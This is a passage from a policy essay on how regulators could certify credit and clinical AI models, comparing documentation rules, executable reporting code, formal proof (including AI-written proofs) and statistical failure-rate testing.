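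The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority put its supervisory statement SS1/23 into effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. The regulator asks these banks to consider applying the statement's controls for models to complex rule-based calculations that aren't models but materially affect business decisions. A waterfall or the JPMorgan spreadsheet could easily qualify.

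SS1/23 also comes closer than the US guidance to asking for an exact description. A bank's documentation should let an independent expert understand the model and reproduce its parameter estimates and results. For the loan model, the expert would have to be able to repeat the training run and recompute the scores. The bank would need more than a few pages of prose to meet this standard, but well-kept code and files could be enough, without any mathematical semantics.

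E-23 and SS1/23 are supervisory expectations, not statutes. The European Union has put more into law. Its AI Act classes scoring individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, so the documentation duties described for health care apply from 2 December 2027, although lenders may incorporate some of them into their existing governance.

EU data protection law also gives applicants a right to an explanation they can understand. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used the personal data, and that a complex mathematical formula would not be enough. So a lender that gave a refused applicant only ⟦G⟧ and all its weights would still have broken the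 law. Unlike an auditor, who needs the exact function, the applicant needs to know what made the difference, such as two missed payments.

### Reporting rules that computers can run

Finance has a working example of regulation in exact, executable form. After the 2008 crisis, governments made banks report their derivatives trades to central databases. Each bank had to interpret and program the reporting rules itself, so the two parties to a trade could report it differently.

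Consider a swap, an agreement to exchange payments, whose payments depend on an amount that starts at $10 million and falls by $1 million a year. After three years, an instruction to report "the notional amount" could mean $10 million or $7 million. In code, someone has to choose:

```
reported amount  =  amount in force on the reporting date
```

The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade association, brings banks together to agree on readings of reporting rules and publishes those readings as code. The code uses the Common Domain Model, a shared description of financial products and events that defines what data a trade contains and what happens to the trade when, for example, one party transfers it to another. Each reporting rule is written as a function that takes this data and produces a field in the report, with a reference to the legal text behind it. ISDA's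 first set of code covered the US rules that took effect in December 2022, and later sets covered the EU, Britain, Japan and other places.

The project's rules are exact enough to remove most disagreements between banks, but they don't have a full formal semantics in the sense of Scott and Strachey. They are written in a special-purpose language with strict types, and a generator turns them into ordinary code such as Java. In practice, a rule means whatever the generated code does. On the scale from prose to machine-checked proof, the project is at the level of an executable reference program, with better data definitions than most such programs have.

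For several reasons, it succeeded where the waterfall program failed. The banks already had to report, so shared code saved them work, and no single issuer had to pay for it. The code makes no predictions, so it avoids the part of the SEC's proposal that issuers feared most. No regulator required anyone to use it. The legal text still governs, so a bank that runs the shared code remains responsible for its reports. If the group misreads a rule, many banks will make the same mistake, but they can correct it in one place.

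### Requests that supervisors could make

In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners have tools they can use without new rules. One of the simplest checks would be to choose 50 past applicants and ask the bank to recompute their scores from the stored application data, the preparation code and the model file. Each score should match the one the bank acted on, bit for bit if possible. A mismatch would reveal a missing file, an unrecorded change or a difference between the model the bank tested and the one it ran.

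Examiners could also ask for a one-line statement of the intended formula beside each spreadsheet calculation that feeds an important model, with two or three worked values that someone else has computed. Before a bank relies on a purchased model, it could negotiate a right for examiners or an independent laboratory to see the code, even if the bank is not allowed to.

The SEC could return to its waterfall program in a narrower form, asking only for the payment rules, written in a language with a fixed, published definition. Investors and vendors would predict defaults themselves. The contract should state whether the code or the prose governs if they conflict. An issuer could then be liable for paying class C the wrong amount under its own rules, but not for failing to predict house prices.

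## What a certification standard could demand, and at what cost

A certification standard could combine requests like these and apply them to both hospitals and banks. For each level of the workflow, it would state what the developer must specify, in what form, what evidence is enough and who checks it. The table below outlines one possible standard. In the table, "small models" means a logistic regression or a network with a few dozen inputs.

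| Level | What the developer must specify | Form | Evidence | Who could check it | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | What each column and the outcome mean | Plain language, signed by a named person | Review of sample records | A doctor or credit officer | Now |
| Data | Every preparation step, including gaps | A formula for each step, plus the code | Changing the test rows changes nothing fitted | Testing laboratory | Now |
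| Training | Data version, code, settings, seed, number of final tests | Machine-readable record | A log of test-set use that the developer can't reset | Testing laboratory | Now |
| Training | A run that gives the same bits when repeated | The same record, plus libraries and hardware | A repeated run | Testing laboratory | Small models only |
| Trained model | The function ⟦G⟧ | Formal semantics of each operator, plus the weights | An independent program gets the same outputs | Testing laboratory | Small models only |
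| Execution | Number format, order of operations, permitted error | An error limit, or "bit for bit" | Stored cases, run on the real server | Laboratory or examiner | Now |
| Execution | What the surrounding software does with the model's output | State machine or logical formulas | Proof | Laboratory with a model checker | Now |
| Intended behaviour | Rules such as the bank's debt rule | Logical formulas | A proof that a separate program can check | Laboratory with a verifier | Small models only |
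| Intended behaviour | A limit on the error rate | A rate, a population and a confidence level | A test on fresh cases | Testing laboratory | Now |
| Intended behaviour | The right answer for every case | None known | None known | Nobody | Not feasible |

Proofs need a formal semantics, so it matters most for the trained model, the behavioural rules and the surrounding software. Plain language is better for defining the outcome column, because doctors and credit officers have to be able to object to the definition.

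The ⟦G⟧ row is limited to small models more because operator definitions are missing than because of any difficulty in principle. That could change soon after the ONNX safety group releases its profile. The limit on behavioural rules will probably last longer, because verifiers still handle some fairly small transformers poorly.

Here is the same requirement applied to the two running examples and to the language model that summarises notes and drafts prescriptions:

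| Level | Hospital alarm | Loan model | Clinical language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Now: what counts as deterioration, how the program fills a missing blood test | Now: what counts as default, when the bank learned each value | Now for the hospital's test notes; not feasible for the supplier's training text |
| Training | Now: full record; exact repetition if the model is small | Now: full record and exact repetition | Not feasible for a hospital that buys a trained model |
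| Trained model | Small models only | Small models only | Not feasible until someone defines the whole system |
| Execution | Now: matching outputs, and paging rules for the software | Now: matching outputs, bit for bit | Now: repeatability tests on a fixed version |
| Intended behaviour | Now: a limit on missed deteriorations. Small models only: consistent risks over time | Now: a limit on prediction error. Small models only: the debt rule | Now: format and permitted actions. Not feasible: a sound diagnosis in free text |

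A bank with a simple loan model could meet every demand except giving the right answer for each applicant. The hospital could come close if its engineers choose a logistic regression over a large network, and a standard would give them a reason to do so. The clinical language model fails at two levels whatever the hospital does, so a rule that required systems to satisfy every row would ban it.

### How existing schemes scale their demands

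A standard can require less where errors do less harm. Common Criteria, the security standard, grades evidence with seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. It distinguishes three kinds of description: informal, in ordinary language; semiformal, in a restricted language with a defined semantics; and formal, in a restricted language with a semantics based on established mathematics. In the 2022 edition, informal descriptions are enough up to EAL4, though they become more detailed and the testing more thorough as the level rises. EAL5 requires a semiformal design. EAL6 adds a formal model of the security policy, and EAL7 adds a formal specification of the product's functions and a formal high-level design.

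The Common Criteria evaluation assurance levels (EALs) grade how thoroughly evaluators have examined a product, not how secure it is. Common Criteria describes EAL4 as the highest level likely to be economical for an existing product line, so a hospital vendor has good reason to settle the exact definitions before it trains a model.

Functional safety standards tie the demand more directly to risk. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, defines four safety integrity levels and lists techniques for writing software requirements. Its 2010 edition makes no recommendation about formal methods at level 1, recommends them at levels 2 and 3, and highly recommends them at level 4. Even at level 4, developers can use another technique if they justify the choice.

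ISO and IEC published a technical report on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** developers can meet existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** they can't fully meet them, but known methods can make up the difference.
- **Class III:** nobody knows a sufficient set of methods.

The program that pages the nurse would be Class I, the alarm's model would probably be Class II, and free-text diagnosis looks like Class III. The report also considers how the technology is used, for example whether it makes safety decisions itself or only helps engineers during development. Because it is a technical report, it contains advice but no requirements. A successor in development, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the advice into requirements.

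ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the most relevant of these documents to neural network verification. It explains how to select and apply formal methods to show that a network is robust. The properties it covers include stability (the answer stays the same throughout a range of inputs), sensitivity (how much the output moves) and reachability (whether the network can produce a given output). The user chooses the range and how much movement is acceptable, so a hospital could follow the standard fully and still choose a range too narrow for the result to be useful.

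### Twenty person-years, then 123 libraries

Formal proof used to cost so much that a general duty to provide it was hard to take seriously. The usual example is seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and processors). A machine-checked proof establishes that its roughly 8,700 lines of C meet their specification. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) puts the work at roughly two person-years to build the kernel and twenty to verify it. At $200,000 per person-year, verification would have cost $4 million. A vendor with 500 hospital customers could recover that by charging each one $8,000, but a single hospital could not justify the expense for a ward alarm.

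Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which the company's language model, Claude, did the proving. Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from fuzz harnesses, small test programs that feed random bytes to a software library to make it crash. Volunteers and companies had already written these for many open-source libraries. The procedure had four steps:

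1. Compile the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V chips, with added checks that turn any invalid use of memory into a crash.
2. Combine that program with a formal semantics of the chip and of Linux to generate a theorem automatically. The theorem states that for every input under 64 megabytes, the program ends normally.
3. Have Claude write a proof in the proof assistant Rocq, which accepts or rejects it.
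4. If Claude finds a real bug, let it patch the library, then generate a new theorem and prove that.

Anthropic's project to formally verify existing software with AI covered 239 entry points in 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a total of around 180 million lines. People still have to trust the harness, the semantics of the chip and of Linux, and Rocq.

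This strongly supports the premise that a formal semantics makes proof possible. Once Theorem had defined what each chip instruction means, nobody had to write a theorem by hand for any of the 123 libraries. The work of defining the semantics was shared across them, as the work of defining ONNX's operators would be across the models that use them.

But most of these proofs establish much less than the one for seL4. They show that a program doesn't crash, along with anything else the harness checks, such as whether compressing and decompressing a file returns the original. An alarm that gave every patient a risk of zero could still be proved not to crash. The proofs also cover only single-threaded programs, whereas a hospital's server probably runs many threads and may use a graphics chip.

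Lim and colleagues object that a harness usually calls a library in just one way. Their example is a small library that reads a file in pieces. Its harness opens the file, reads once and closes it, and a proof can show that this never fails. The library has a bug, though. It limits each read to the size of the whole file rather than to what is left. Take a 64-byte file and a client that asks for 40 bytes twice:

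```
first read:    bytes  1 to 40     correct
second read:   bytes 41 to 80     16 bytes past the end
```

The theorem is true, but the library is still unsafe for any program that reads twice. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that try every permitted sequence of calls, and have published them for 29 libraries as a challenge. Proofs about these harnesses are harder because the sequences can be arbitrarily long.

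In the same project, according to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows RFC 1950, a written standard for the format. People had agreed on that standard long before, so Claude had a specification to prove the code against. If machine learning had an equally exact standard for its operators, AI might be able to prove that the routines banks and hospitals run follow it, at a cost those institutions could afford.

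The cost of proving financial rules may also be falling. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that every transaction a blockchain accepts can pay its processing fee. In July 2025 the proof took four person-weeks by hand. The company now expects that AI agents could do more than 95 percent of the work, but it has not measured this.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

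A proof assistant can't check whether a theorem is worth proving. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a test of AI systems that translate mathematics into formal statements. One system received a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false step became provable.

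The ward alarm's output limit could suffer the same fate:

```
if breathing rate > 30 and systolic pressure < 90, then risk ≥ 0.3
```

Suppose the engineer forgets that the network's inputs are scaled to between 0 and 1, and applies the rule to the scaled values. No scaled breathing rate exceeds 30, so the rule holds for every network, including one that always returns zero. The verifier will report almost at once that the rule is proved.

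A standard could catch this with little extra work by asking for two examples with every proved rule: a realistic patient who meets the rule's conditions, and a deliberately faulty model that breaks it. The engineer in this case would find neither. Veit similarly requires each kernel test to catch a faulty kernel.

AI doesn't yet write specifications as well as it writes proofs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, cite a system whose formal versions of graduate-level mathematics compiled 89.5 percent of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5 percent. In another test, AI-written descriptions of real distributed systems scored near 100 percent on syntax but about 46 percent on agreement with the code.

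*SWE-Proof* (2026) separates the two skills more directly. It tested an AI agent on fixing reported software problems. The agent resolved 85.0 percent unaided and between 94.0 and 96.2 percent when given a correct formal specification. It did no better than unaided when it wrote its own specification and proved the code against it.

Human readers can miss specification errors too. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a security software project in which an encryption routine always packed two bits into each number, which was correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. Every proof succeeded because the specification contained the same mistake, and only ordinary tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed it. A standard that accepted proofs in place of all such tests would have accepted the faulty routine. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends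 testing the specification itself, including with random inputs.

### Certifying a failure rate

The main alternative to proof is to measure how often the model fails, without examining its internal workings. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose certifying models in two stages. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure rate and a range of conditions, such as glare on a camera or typing errors in a question. A laboratory then samples the model's behaviour in that range and calculates an upper bound on the true failure rate. The model passes if the bound is no higher than the authority's limit.

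For the sampling, the laboratory takes a case that the model classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It checks whether these numbers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and transforms them if they don't. It then uses the fitted curve to estimate the chance that the model's confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a threshold on an altered copy. It repeats this for many cases, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

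The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which also underlies the bound for held-out test cases. If α is the accepted chance of passing a model that should fail, then

```
cases needed = ln(1/α) / (2 × margin²)
margin       = permitted failure rate − measured failure rate
```

Suppose a regulator lets the ward alarm miss at most 10 percent of deteriorations, the alarm misses 5 percent in the test, and α is 0.05. The margin is 0.05, so the hospital needs 3.0 / 0.005, or about 600 deteriorating patients. If 2 percent of patients deteriorate, it needs the records of about 30,000 stays. A group of hospitals could collect that many, but certifying the alarm separately for different types of patient would take another 600 deteriorating patients of each type.

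| Permitted rate | Measured rate | α | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.05 | 600 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.01 | 92,000 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.01 | 23,000 |
| One in a billion | 0 | 0.01 | 2.3 billion billion |

Hoeffding's inequality requires more test cases than necessary when failures are rare. If no test case fails, the exact calculation behind the rule of three requires only 459 cases for the third row and 4.6 billion for the last. The regulator should let applicants use the exact calculation.

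The example above counts every missed deterioration, but Levy and Perl's procedure starts only from cases the model already gets right, so it measures how stable those answers are. The sepsis model that missed 67 percent of cases at Michigan could have earned an excellent score on the other 33 percent. A standard that adopted their procedure for medical devices would have to add an ordinary accuracy test.

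The assumption of a normal distribution is a further weakness. Levy and Perl apply the framework to a car's emergency braking and adopt aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. In a normal distribution, a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the mean. A few thousand samples can show that the middle of the curve looks normal, but they contain almost no information about its shape that far out. The method's estimates were within 1 percent of exact results for small collision-avoidance networks. That is impressive for a calculation that took under 16 minutes, but it doesn't validate a claim about a one-in-a-billion failure rate.

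The units also differ, since the aviation limit applies to an hour of operation and the sampling gives a rate per picture. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour. If the system failed on one picture in a billion, and the failures were independent, it would fail about once in 9,000 hours.

When the numbers don't follow a bell curve even after transformation, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of conditions until they do, and listing the excluded conditions on the certificate. This problem often occurs when typing errors are added to a language model's input. A buyer has good reason to check those exclusions first, because the narrower range may leave out the way patients actually type.

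Even so, the approach works for models that no verifier can handle, and it forces an authority to say in public how many failures it will accept. For the ward alarm, a well-run test of missed deteriorations would be better evidence than a proof of robustness. For failures that must almost never happen, developers would do better to prove properties of simple software around the model.

### What a strict rule would keep out

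Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is a good test of what patients might lose under a strict rule. The company published a study of it in *Science* on 22 October 2026. In *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain that the system receives a short summary of a case, asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. A second program answers from the full case record, and invents a realistic result if the record doesn't contain the test. A judge program scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

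EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

According to DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), MAI-DxO uses one language model to play five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who watches the cost of tests. In one case, a patient had weak legs, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 alone investigated nerve disease, while the five-role version identified the patient's gastric bypass and low fruit intake, and confirmed scurvy with a vitamin C test.

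Nobody has a formal specification of a correct diagnosis, so a rule that demanded one would exclude this system. If the results carried over to real patients, doctors working alone on such hard cases would lose as many as 47 correct diagnoses in every 100. The size of that potential loss is the best argument against a strict rule.

The true loss is probably smaller than the simulations suggest, because the physicians were generalists working alone, and a real hospital would send a puzzling case to specialists. As EconoTimes points out, the simulations didn't measure whether anyone's health improved. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will use the system and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors'.

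A standard could still require a lot of a system like MAI-DxO. If nobody used the 304 cases to choose the system's design, Hoeffding's inequality implies, with 95 percent confidence, that its true accuracy on similar cases is at least 76 percent. That condition needs checking, because Nori and colleagues report combined results for validation and test cases, and developers normally consult validation cases while they work. The standard could require a fresh set of cases and a fixed version of the judge program, since a more lenient judge would raise the score. It could also require ordinary software that blocks any diagnostic test outside an approved list. MAI-DxO could then advise doctors without a definition of the right diagnosis, much as Utah's prescribing system works from a short list.

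### Trade secrets, updates and assessors

An exact definition of a trained model includes its weights, which vendors will want to keep secret. An accredited laboratory could examine the model in confidence and publish only its results and a cryptographic hash of the model file. A hospital could then use the hash to confirm that it has installed the same model.

Secrecy protects simple models less than vendors may think. Anyone who can submit 31 suitably different applications to a logistic regression with 30 inputs, and see the exact scores, can solve 31 linear equations to recover all 30 weights and the intercept.

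Frequent updates add to the work of keeping any certificate valid. After each retraining, the bank has to rerun the verifier and repeat the statistical test. Levy and Perl note that a laboratory can retest an updated model without seeing inside it, but can't keep reusing the same test cases without correcting for the reuse. Suppose the ward alarm's vendor may submit up to 20 candidates for one release, stops at the first that passes, and learns only whether each has passed. To keep the overall chance of a wrong pass at 5 percent, the laboratory has to replace ln(1/0.05) with ln(20/0.05), which doubles the number of deteriorations it needs from 600 to about 1,200. A test of that size is feasible, but the 5 percent limit holds only if somebody counts the attempts.

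Assessors may be harder to find than test cases. Few people can read a logical formula and also know when a septic patient needs antibiotics. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that once machines check proofs at almost no cost, the scarce resource is human judgment about whether the formal statement matches what people meant. It recommends assigning this work to named people with time set aside for it, because otherwise the work "will silently fail to happen". A certification body could pair a clinician with a formal methods engineer and have both sign the list of rules.

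### Properties that are easy to prove

A vendor required to prove something will be tempted to prove whatever is easiest. For example, it could prove that an alarm's risk estimate never changes by more than 0.02 when the pulse changes by a thousandth of a beat per minute. That result would be true and exact, but it would not help a nurse.

Properties that are easy to state can be important. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study of online banking software, relies on simple conservation rules that customers care about very much, for example that a transfer between accounts neither creates nor destroys money. The study also states that its proofs concern the specification and don't establish that the AI-written code follows it.

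Common Criteria lets groups of buyers, rather than the vendor, choose the requirements. They can write a protection profile, a list of security requirements for a whole type of product, before any particular product is evaluated. Hospitals could write one for ward alarms, starting from the ways an alarm can hurt a patient. Each vendor would then report against the full list. The infusion-pump researchers reported this way when they said they had proved 20 of 97 requirements, whereas listing only those 20 would have made the pump look completely verified.
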